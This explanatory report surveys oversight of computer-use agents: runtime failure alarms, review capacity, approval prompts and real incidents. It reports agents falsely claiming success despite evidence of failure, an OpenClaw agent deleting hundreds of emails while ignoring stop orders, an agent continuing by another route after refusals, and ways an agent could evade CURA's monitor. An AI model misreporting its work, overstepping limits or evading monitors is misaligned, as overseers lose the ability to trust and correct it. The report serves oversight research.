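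An agent that checks the screen carefully can still miss an error if the screen is wrong. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 519 pairs of web tasks for *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. Each pair uses the same request on a normal site and on one altered to misbehave in a way that a competent user could detect and work around. Some altered sites report a successful save although the server has stored nothing, which an agent could discover by reading the record again.

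The alterations lowered the pass rates of six browser agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, by an average of 22.9 points. The pass rate of people attempting a subset of the tasks for the first time fell by 10.0 points. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The agents failed 70% of the time on the tasks with fabricated success. Three other agents that worked from screenshots alone more often failed by repeating an action or otherwise running out of steps, which a user would at least notice.

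An agent that fails a task often already has evidence of the failure. *RUIBench* (2026) found this problem in coding agents that control robots rather than computer screens. Claude Code said it had completed the task in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. A fresh model, given only the final images that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Alerting the agent whenever a single action failed, which doesn't check whether the whole task succeeded, helped much less. It lowered the share of failures with a false claim from 87.5% to 81.2%.

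An agent's statement that it has verified its work is weak evidence that the work is correct. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed tasks that an agent had attempted through a text terminal. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it claimed to have verified all requirements.

### Refusing tasks that can't be done

Some requests are impossible from the start, because a file is missing or the software lacks a needed feature. An agent that checks for this before acting can decline without changing anything. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates these tasks from "traps", in which the obstacle appears only during the work. For example, a hotel site might require a local phone number on the last page of a booking. The agent can't discover this by checking at the start, so it has to be prepared to stop partway through.

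Kumar and colleagues built a system with an initial check of this kind. It has three parts, all using the model qwen3.7-plus:

- The *feasibility gate* inspects files, installed programs and windows, searches the web if necessary, and decides whether the task is possible.
- The *planner* receives the gate's findings and writes a short list of milestones. Each describes a state to reach, such as "the file is saved on the desktop", and leaves the method open.
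- The *executor* works from screenshots for up to 100 steps and ends the run by calling either "done" or "fail".

Of the 27 impossible tasks in the benchmark, the gate refused 20, and it refused no feasible ones. A refusal cost less than a cent on average, while each of the seven misses cost about 37 cents and ended in a false claim of success. On 14 tasks, the gate used all 20 of its turns without reaching a verdict, and the system then treated the task as feasible without recording any doubt. The inspection was not strictly read-only, since the gate could click through menus and in one run left a temporary file on the desktop.

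### How the failures in the CURA study ended

The system completed 290 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 80.3%. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with the executor reporting success, six ran out of steps, and one was stopped by a content filter at the model's provider. The executor never used "fail" to report a failure in roughly 9,100 calls.

Many of these runs contained signs of trouble. The researchers searched the executor's reasoning for 16 phrases fixed in advance, such as "not working" and "try again". At least one appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, compared with 131 of the 290 successful ones. In one failed run the executor wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles", and in another that it should declare the task infeasible. Both runs ended with "done". Of the 64 false claims, 61 mentioned no obstacle, so a user who read only those closing messages would not have known about any trouble.

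The software had a stage named "verifying" between the executor's claim and the end of the run, but this stage only logged the claim and reported success.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, and they didn't study agents that try to evade monitoring. The executor's instructions may more simply explain at least part of the result. One passage required it to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task impossible, but a later one reserved "fail" for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told it not to second-guess the gate. On four of the seven impossible tasks that the gate let through, the executor correctly wrote that the task couldn't be done but then deferred to the gate.

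That accounts for only a few of the 64 false claims, since 57 came from tasks that were possible. But the instructions also gave the executor no clear way to report that it had tried and failed. A system with better instructions might report failure more often. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, declared failure 142 times on the same tasks, though only 44.9% of its claims of success were true. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that greater ability made the stronger one less likely to report its failures.

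The stronger system's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time, but they were much less reliable after long runs. Of the claims made within ten steps, 88% were correct, compared with only 41% of those made after more than fifty steps. A user with no other information would be better off checking the long runs first.

### An alarm outside the agent

CURA, short for Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents, is a monitor that works without asking the agent how things are going. It reads records that the surrounding software already keeps and makes no language-model calls of its own. After each step it updates six signals:

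- how often phrases such as "another way" have appeared over the last ten steps
- how unusual the step is for its type of action, judged by its duration, the change on the screen, and the length of the output and reasoning
- how far the new screenshot differs from what a simple predictor, trained on successful runs, expected
- how many tokens the model produced
- how the run's visits are spread over different screens
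- how new the current screen is, since a run that stops reaching new screens is more likely to be stuck

The signals use different units, so CURA first expresses each one as a distance from its normal value:

S_t = Σ_j sign_j × (s_{j,t} − μ_j) / σ_j

Here s_{j,t} is signal j at step t, while μ_j and σ_j are its mean and standard deviation. The sign is +1 or −1, chosen so that a larger value always means more risk. S_t therefore measures how suspicious one step looks. CURA then adds up the suspicion over the run:

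W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + S_t − k)

The sum, W_t, starts at zero. The constant k is 0.5, so a mildly unusual step adds nothing, and a run of ordinary steps brings the sum back down. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long smooth stretch doesn't offset later trouble. The alarm goes off when W_t reaches a threshold. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and have used it since the 1950s to detect when a process starts to go wrong.

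Suppose the agent is entering dates on the hotel site and the threshold is 16.97, one of the values in the study. The scores below are invented.

| Step | What happens | S_t | W_{t−1} + S_t − 0.5 | W_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The calendar opens | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | The next page loads slowly | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | The arrival date goes in normally | −3.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | The departure date doesn't register | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
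| 5 | The agent writes "try again" and repeats the click | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | The same screen returns | 3.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 7 | The agent writes at length about "another way" | 6.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |

The slow page at step 2 has no lasting effect because the next step goes well. Problems accumulate from step 4 onwards and set off the alarm at step 7, although no single step comes close to the threshold.

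To set the threshold, the researchers used only successful runs. They used some to estimate the normal values and set others aside for calibration. A false alarm was an alarm at any point in a run that would have succeeded. On the calibration runs, they tried thresholds from high to low, using a statistical test to check that the false alarm rate stayed within a chosen limit. They stopped at the first threshold that failed the test and kept the one before it. With a limit of 10%, the procedure gives 95% confidence that the true false alarm rate is no higher than 10%, as long as future runs resemble the calibration runs.

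| Limit on false alarms | Threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Median steps left when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

At the middle setting, the alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures, with a median of 31 steps still to go. It also went off in 19 of the 290 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, so about three in five alarms were correct. In repeated tests that kept some successful runs entirely separate, the alarm at this setting caught 41% of failures on average, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%.

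### What to do when the alarm goes off

The crudest response to a flagged run is to stop it. With a threshold tuned to flag 10% of successful runs, this saved 28.3% of output tokens but lowered the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Kumar and colleagues got better results by adding a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks, leaving out one reserved for a case study, and used the looser 20% setting. When the alarm went off, the stronger model read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screenshot. It could then add a short correction or make the agent plan again, at most twice per task. It intervened in 38 of the 70 runs, and the system completed 23 of the tasks it had previously failed.

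Having Claude Opus 5 write the plan for every failed task also recovered 23 tasks, the same number as the alarm, which involved the stronger model in about half the runs. Neither figure measures how much the help contributed, because some tasks succeed on a second attempt anyway. The researchers consider 13 of the changed outcomes in each group consistent with chance. They also didn't test calling in the stronger model at random moments, which would have shown how much the alarm's timing mattered.

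A real deployment would also lose some tasks to false alarms. The same setting flagged 46 of the original 290 successes, and when the researchers reran those with the stronger model on call, 38 succeeded again. With 23 tasks gained and eight lost, the total rises from 290 to 305 of 361, or 84.5%. An alarm could also call in a person, but the study didn't test whether people would do as well with the same information.

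### What the alarm misses

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. Even at the loosest setting, the alarm missed about two in five failures.

The alarm tends to miss failures in which the agent takes a few normal-looking steps, gets something wrong and confidently declares success. At the 10% setting, it caught 61% of failures on tasks spanning several applications, where agents often struggle for a long time. It caught two of nine in the browser and none of the five in the media player and word processor. It would probably also miss a wrong date on a short hotel booking.

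A mistaken plan can't always be detected from the agent's behaviour either. In one document-editing task, the planner made wrong assumptions about style and ordered deletions that the task didn't call for. The executor carried them out smoothly and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. With correct content in the plan, the same executor scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. To catch such errors, Kumar and colleagues suggest a separate tool that examines the plan itself, for example by sorting the planned edits into those backed by evidence and those based on assumptions.

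One recommendation for quick, quiet failures is to check the work when the agent claims success. A cheap model that judged from a single screenshot whether anything unexpected had happened did no better than chance. *RUIBench* suggests that asking a fresh model at the end whether the requested result is there may work better.

Counting output tokens provides much of the same information as CURA's alarm. Given a random failed run and a random successful one, CURA's combined score, computed after the runs end, ranks the failed run as riskier 82.8% of the time. The total number of output tokens does so 80.2% of the time, and the difference isn't statistically significant. CURA's advantage is clearer during a run. At the 10% setting, it caught 41% of failures, against 34% for an alarm based only on tokens, and at the 20% setting it caught 56%, against 38%. At the strictest setting, the token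 alarm caught slightly more failures.

The thresholds also don't carry over between systems. When a stronger model took over the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled. All the results come from 71 failures of one system on one benchmark. An agent with a reason to avoid detection could write less, keep its runs short and leave out phrases such as "not working". Kumar and colleagues advise against ever training an agent against its own monitor, since this would teach it to hide the signs of failure.

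### Other ways to predict failure

An alarm can also learn from an operator's records of past failures. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained one on the final outcomes of earlier runs and tested it on four sets of tasks, one of them involving websites. With a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, it flagged 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the set. These figures aren't directly comparable with CURA's, because the agents and tasks differed. *PrefixGuard* also used a simplified version of the alarm to check customer-service runs against five rules, and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successful.

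Detectors of this kind can't flag a problem until there is some sign of it. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) examined failed dialogues and agent runs and found that only a small fraction of turns had much bearing on the outcome, and that these often came late. By then, an agent may already have sent a message or paid for a hotel room.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) addresses the gap in CURA's guarantee by bounding the probability of missed failures as well as false alarms. In a test with a small coding agent that didn't operate a screen, the monitor saved 34.5% of tokens and interrupted 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. It raised the precision of the agent's output only from 18.3% to 21.6%.

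## How fast agents act and how much of it a person can review

Researchers have described computer-use agents as both too slow to use and too fast to supervise. In 2025, *OSWorld-Human* called the leading systems practically unusable because they needed tens of minutes for tasks that take a person a few minutes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents generate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, though they cite no measurement for this.

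Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can overwhelm a reviewer in several ways. It may act quickly, run for so long that the reviewer's attention lapses, or be one of several agents running in parallel. It may also reach the one decision that needs human judgment at an unpredictable moment. Faster models make the speed problem worse, but a slow agent can cause the other three.

### Measured step times

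In one *OSWorld-Human* task, Agent S2 had to create a user account with access to a single folder. The agent took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, or about 48 seconds a step. GTA1, another leading agent of the time, took 54 steps and almost twice as long. Changing the line spacing of two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because each call to the model included the history of the run.

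OpenAI's 2025 computer-use model was also slow. In tests reported in *OSExpert* (2026), it ran for 240 to 361 seconds on tasks that human experts finished in 11 to 48 seconds on average, and it almost always failed. Some phone agents acted within seconds, so no single step time was typical. But a person watching Agent S2 had ample time to look at every click.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed newer agents on identical virtual machines, using 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0. The agents submitted their actions in batches. The table shows the time per action and per batch, calculated by dividing the average task time by the average number of each.

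| Agent and reasoning setting | Tasks | Time per task | Actions per task | Seconds per action | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | Short | 86 s | 24 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Short | 90 s | 19 | 4.7 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | Short | 127 s | 20 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Short | 444 s | 54 | 8.3 | 37.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | Long | 23 min | 316 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
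| GPT-6 Astra, low | Long | 15 min | 151 | 6.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | Long | 23 min | 201 | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | Long | 80 min | 387 | 12.5 | 72.7 |

The fastest of these agents took about a tenth as long per action as Agent S2, although the tasks differed. They were still a little slower than the people timed for *OS-Omni*, who averaged 67.5 actions in 201 seconds, or about three seconds each, on that benchmark's own tasks.

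GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.7 seconds per action, but it works in bursts. On short tasks, each batch of three or so actions took about 13 seconds on the model's side. The computer then took about 2.4 seconds to carry out the actions and return a screenshot, and much of that was a built-in pause to let the application catch up. Someone watching would see a still screen for about 13 seconds, then several changes at once. In an experimental setup without the pause, a click took 28 milliseconds and typing 100 characters took 15 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to step in between two actions.

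Limiting an agent to one action per reply makes it possible to stop each action separately, but it slows the agent down. When Aggarwal and colleagues imposed this limit on GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6%, while the average task time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. That 44% increase doesn't include any time for human review.

More reasoning can also leave less to review. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, took 492 seconds and 56 model calls per task at its low reasoning setting, partly because it kept repeating actions that didn't work. At the medium setting it took 268 seconds and about 33 calls, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%.

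### How much one person can review

Suppose an agent takes *a* seconds for each action and a person needs *r* seconds to review one. That person can then fully review the work of at most

a / r

agents. The following figures are illustrations, and the review time of five seconds is an assumption. At ten seconds per action, one person can keep up with two agents. At one second per action, the same person can review only a fifth of one agent's work. With the measured 4.7 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, the result is 0.94, so a reviewer who never looked away would fall slightly behind a single agent. For Agent S2 at 48 seconds, the result is more than nine.

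A person can compare a marked button with a price in five seconds. Checking whether the content of a drafted email is right takes much longer, which reduces the person's capacity proportionally. The formula also assumes that the person switches between agents instantly and never tires, so real capacity will be lower. Reviewing whole batches helps only if related actions take less time to check together than separately. At five seconds per action, a GPT-6 Astra batch of about three actions would take about 16 seconds to review, slightly longer than the agent took to produce it.

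If the agent must wait for approval before each of *N* steps, the run takes longer by

N × (r + w)

where *w* is the time before the person turns to the request. Take a booking of 30 steps and a review time of five seconds. The table compares an approver who is already looking at the screen with one who is doing something else and takes 20 seconds to respond.

| | No approvals | Approver at the screen | Approver busy elsewhere |
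|---|---|---|---|
| Agent at 10 s per step | 5 min | 7.5 min | 17.5 min |
| Agent at 3 s per step | 1.5 min | 4 min | 14 min |

The faster agent finishes in less than a third of the slower agent's time when working alone, but it saves only a fifth of the time when a busy person has to approve its actions. With approvals, it waits for about 12 of its 14 minutes, so users have more reason to switch approvals off as agents get faster.

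Long runs and parallel agents add to the reviewer's workload even when no agent acts faster. If a person spent five seconds reviewing each action, the 316 actions that Claude Opus 5 averaged on the long tasks would take 26 minutes to review, three minutes longer than the run itself. With three agents in parallel, each acting every six seconds, a person has a new action to review every two seconds. Products that run agents in a background window make it easy to end up with several running at once.

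Checking the agent only at intervals reduces the user's load, but it works poorly if the important decision can come at any time. Suppose the user looks at the agent for five seconds once a minute, and the page with the pre-ticked insurance box is on the screen for 15 seconds. The user then has a one in three chance of seeing the page, and a lower chance if the agent opens and leaves it within a single batch. No regular schedule can guarantee that the user will see a particular page.

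### Why watching fails even when the agent is slow

At Agent S2's pace, a person had time to review everything, but watching a slow process is still hard. *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial control rooms, describes how designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice as the machine improves, but still has to handle the most difficult cases. Bainbridge also cited laboratory research on vigilance that found even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Several of the agents that Aggarwal and colleagues timed averaged longer than that on long tasks.

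A person watching an agent also has to understand what is on the screen. Automation researchers use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving the relevant facts and understanding what they mean. People gain much of this awareness by doing a task themselves. Someone who finds a hotel by hand remembers rejecting two cheaper rooms because they weren't refundable. A user who looks up as the agent reaches the payment page sees a total of €296 but doesn't know which offers the agent skipped. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris named this lack of awareness the "out-of-the-loop performance problem" in 1995.

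A better interface can't help much if the overseer has stopped paying attention. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues point out that effective oversight also depends on the overseer's self-control and intentions.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce a lot of material that is often hard to interpret, and they ask for approval frequently. Users respond by taking shortcuts, lose track of the task, and gradually lose the skills needed to catch errors. If developers then train agents on those users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny even more.

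The parts of this argument rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Support that Mitchell and colleagues offer | Based on people using agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce material faster than people can review it | No source cited | No |
| Repeated approvals wear down attention | Company and practitioner accounts, research on supervising unmanned vehicles | Partly, mostly coding agents |
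| Users judge agents' work by quick shortcuts | Interviews and an early study of software engineers | Yes, coding agents |
| Monitoring erodes situation awareness | Automation research from 1983 and 1995 | No |
| Using AI erodes skills | Studies of doctors with AI-assisted colonoscopy and of people writing essays with chatbots | No |
| Careless approvals train agents to discourage scrutiny | Reasoning from research on chatbots that flatter their users | No |

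The analogies are reasonable because Bainbridge's argument depends only on what the machine leaves for the person to do, which is much the same for someone watching an agent. The claim about lost skills is weaker, since a doctor who uses AI in colonoscopies repeats one specialised examination many times, while someone who hands over a hotel booking may have little skill to lose. A single round of interviews can't show that anyone's skills declined. Showing that supervision caused a decline would take a study that follows the same people over months of overseeing agents and compares them with people who do the work by hand.

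The agent-specific evidence also comes from fewer independent sources than there are papers, because Passi is an author of this paper, of *The Oversight Fallacy* and of the most detailed developer interviews that it cites.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which requires following a plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people's abilities decline.

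Their remedies mostly come from other fields. One is to plant known errors in an agent's output and check whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Others are enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest tracking whether a person's review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, though they warn that employers could misuse these records to assess staff. Planted errors seem especially useful because they would directly measure what the thesis only infers.

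### A supervised agent on manipulative websites

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested people who were watching a computer-use agent. They built 16 websites, each with a different "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For example, one site had a pre-ticked box for sharing data, and another made registration look compulsory when it wasn't. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on the other eight.

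The participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Although the study was about live supervision, the researchers used recordings, partly to avoid long waits while the agent worked. This probably made supervision easier than in practice, because pausing had no downside and the clips were short.

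Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 patterns, equally often for four, and less often for two. On average across the patterns, supervised runs avoided it about 85% of the time, compared with 72% for people working alone. Only about 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so one person's choice could change the result for a pattern by about nine percentage points.

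Much of the improvement probably came from the agent, although Tang and colleagues credit human oversight. When Operator worked without supervision in an earlier phase of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user at the other five. On those 11, the manipulation was avoided in at least 91% of supervised runs. The human supervisor's contribution is clearer in the other five.

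| Manipulation at which Operator stopped to ask | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

People did much better with the first two when supervising. With disguised information and unnecessary registration, the manipulation still succeeded in most supervised runs. Some participants working alone had accepted registration because many websites require it, and a supervisor with the same habit would have no reason to object.

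Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Stopping protected them from the manipulation but left the task unfinished. They didn't always recognise the manipulation they had avoided. They said they had noticed none in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to "attentional tunneling," meaning that people looked at what the agent was looking at. Several participants examined only the product it had selected and missed false claims of scarcity on the others. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. The display made this worse by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, often missing actions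 as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice because the display showed only what it was doing.

Participants were willing to let the agent fill in forms and search, but many wanted to make purchases and choose between reasonable options themselves. They usually checked the agent's work carefully when it explicitly asked for confirmation, and otherwise tended to let it continue. The experiment lasted about an hour and involved few such requests, so it can't show how long they would stay this careful.

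### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about overseeing coding agents. Twelve of the developers used such agents every day, and 12 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The paper describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it worked, and reviewing the result.

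Most of the developers never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked generally skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because of how the developers assigned work. The developers divided large tasks into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly and that they could test separately, so they needed only to glance at the agent's work in progress, or they skipped monitoring and checked the finished piece. Dividing tasks this way keeps runs short and makes the timing of review predictable, since it comes at the end of each piece.

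The developers took an unusually long run, or too many exchanges with the agent, as signs that it had gone off task. One developer found that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent began doing things nobody had asked for. CURA collects similar signals automatically, but a person picks them up only by happening to notice how long the agent has been running.

Seeing a problem early was also of limited use. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a mid-run correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Reading the agent's reasoning helped only to a degree, because an agent could sound as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

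Much of the work therefore shifted to the end. The agents produced a lot of unfamiliar code, which the developers found slower to read than their own. After each correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. One developer still read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run almost freely on prototypes.

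The interviews show what these developers did, but not how many errors they missed. Their habit of skipping live monitoring is also riskier with computer-use agents. A developer can usually read and test new code before using it, but when an agent submits a form or sends a message through a live website, the effect is immediate, and a later review can find it but not prevent it.

### An inbox that its owner couldn't save in time

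In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to sort through an overfull email inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, a summary of TechCrunch's report, Yue had first tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well enough that she came to trust it. She had also told it to confirm before acting, but on the real inbox it began deleting messages at high speed.

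Yue noticed and used her phone to order the agent to stop, repeatedly, but it carried on. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her as writing, "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

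These accounts all come from Yue's posts and screenshots, and they don't specify whether the agent used the screen or a direct connection to the mailbox. Yue believed that the size of the real inbox had triggered compaction, a shortening of the agent's history that can drop an earlier instruction, such as the one to ask first. If the small inbox didn't trigger compaction, it would not have revealed the problem.

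Yue was an expert, was paying attention and recognised the error as it happened, but took time to reach a control that worked. If an agent deleted one message a second, a hypothetical rate, a user who needed two minutes to reach the computer would lose another 120 messages. Both of Yue's safeguards also depended on the agent, which had to remember the instruction to confirm and obey the messages telling it to stop.

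## Asking approval for single actions

With an enforced approval prompt, the program that carries out the clicks holds an action back until a person answers. Unlike Yue's instruction to confirm before acting, this doesn't depend on the agent's memory. OpenAI tells developers using its computer-use tool that a model's request to act is not the user's permission, and that instructions to the model can support software controls but not replace them.

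### What happens at a prompt

Asking approval for single actions requires a way to select which actions need it. For Google's Gemini models, a safety system checks each proposed action and either allows it, blocks it or marks it `require_confirmation`, with a short explanation. Seven categories of action can trigger a confirmation request: payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files and stored data, cookie and privacy banners, and legal terms. The developer's program shows the request to the user, carries out the action only if the user approves, and reports the approval to the model with the result. Developers can turn off some of the categories, but Google warns that the model may still require confirmation.

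The prompt should then tell the user enough to decide. OpenAI wants the prompt to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use any data. Before the agent enters personal details, it should state what it will share, with whom and why. In the Lisbon booking, "Send your name and email address to the hotel to hold the room" meets this standard, while "Type text into the field" doesn't.

A user's approval can cover more than one action. In the newer side panel of Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, the user can allow an action once, allow everything on that website, or deny the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, some actions, such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information, still need separate approval after the user has allowed a whole site.

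After the user approves a click, one of OpenAI's sample programs checks again, just before clicking, that the approved control is still under the pointer, because the page may have changed while the user was reading.

When a user refuses an action, the application can end the run or send the model feedback and let it continue, as Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* describes. If the run continues, OpenAI wants the program to report to the model what did and didn't happen. Refusals are still hard to carry out, because agents are built to find another way when something blocks them, and they can't tell from a bare "no" which alternatives the user would also reject. A user who declines a €296 hotel payment may dislike the hotel, think the price is wrong, or prefer to enter the payment personally.

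*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, "don't read my passwords file" leaves the agent free to get the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" rules that out too.

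When the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, refuses an action, the agent receives an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Codex may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask the user. The user can override the refusal for one retry of exactly that action, although the reviewer may still block the retry.

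### Four ways to decide when to ask

*Approval of every action* requires no judgment about risk. Claude in Chrome offers it as a manual mode. A 30-step booking would produce about 30 prompts, nearly all for harmless clicks on calendars and search boxes.

*Risk-gated confirmation* limits the prompts to actions classed as consequential. OpenAI used it for its Operator agent and classed actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. When an agent buys shoes, for instance, searching needs no approval but completing the purchase does. The hotel booking might need two prompts, one before the agent enters the guest's details and one before it pays. The weakness is that clicks are hard to classify. If the system mistakes a payment button for a harmless one, the user never sees a prompt.

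With *approval per application or website*, the user decides where the agent may act. The Codex app needs the user's approval before it uses each application on a Mac, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* describes an "Always allow" option that the user can later withdraw in the settings. Anthropic's desktop agent also needs approval for each application. It blocks some sensitive ones by default, such as trading platforms, and automatically refuses any on the user's blocklist. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, limits each approval to the current session and flags applications that give access to the command line, files or system settings.

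With approval per application, the hotel booking might need only one prompt, for the browser. But the same browser may be signed in to the user's email and bank, so that approval can cover those accounts too. OpenAI advises users to keep sensitive applications closed unless the task requires them, and to stay present for payments and account settings. Approval per website is narrower, but one approval still covers both a search and a purchase on the same site.

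*Standing rules* answer a whole class of requests in advance with "allow", "ask" or "never". The most common is "always allow". Such a rule reduces prompts only if it is broad enough to apply often, but a broader rule is also more likely to cover something the user didn't foresee. For Codex, OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as allowing one test command, over rules that allow every Python program.

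Products combine these methods. Anthropic's Claude Cowork asks permission for each application when it uses the computer, and requires an explicit "Allow" before it permanently deletes files.

### Current rules for computer use

The companies classify similar actions quite differently.

| Action | OpenAI's guidance for developers | Claude in Chrome | Google's built-in checks and sample instructions |
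|---|---|---|---|
| Paying | Ask immediately before | Prohibited | Ask immediately before |
| Sending a message | Ask immediately before | No separate rule | Ask immediately before |
| Deleting data | Ask immediately before | Permanent deletion prohibited | May ask, but developers can switch off this check |
| Entering sensitive data | Ask, unless the user has approved this specific use | Ask; card and identity data prohibited | Ask |
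| Logging in | The original request can be enough | No separate rule | Ask |

Claude in Chrome can't complete a hotel booking, so the user has to pay. This prevents the agent from charging the user's card for the wrong room, but it leaves the last part of the task undone. OpenAI requires the user to take over in fewer cases, including the last step of changing a password and bypassing a browser's security warning.

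OpenAI also treats a clear initial request as approval for uploading files, moving or renaming them, and accepting "are you sure?" warnings from other software. Those warnings are approval prompts meant for a person, so the user loses an existing checkpoint if the agent is allowed to answer them.

Both OpenAI and Google want the agent to do as much as possible before it asks. In its sample instructions, Google tells the model to fill in the whole form and stop just before the final, irreversible click. The user is then interrupted only once and can inspect the complete form. OpenAI makes an exception for sensitive data, because it counts typing such data into a form as sending it. A web page can read a field before anyone presses "Submit".

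Software enforces some of these rules, while others depend on the model following them. Google's longest list of actions that need confirmation, for example, is a sample instruction for developers to give the model. Anthropic's guide lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, but also describes "Skip all approvals" as a mode in which Claude doesn't pause to ask.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

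Few people notice a dangerous request among routine ones, judging by the largest experiment on the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid professional testers who used a coding agent in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

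Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Even early on, about five in six testers approved the command, so keeping everyone as alert as they were at the beginning would still let most of these commands through. The decline may also overstate the effect of repetition if the testers who clicked fastest were the ones who reached 50 prompts.

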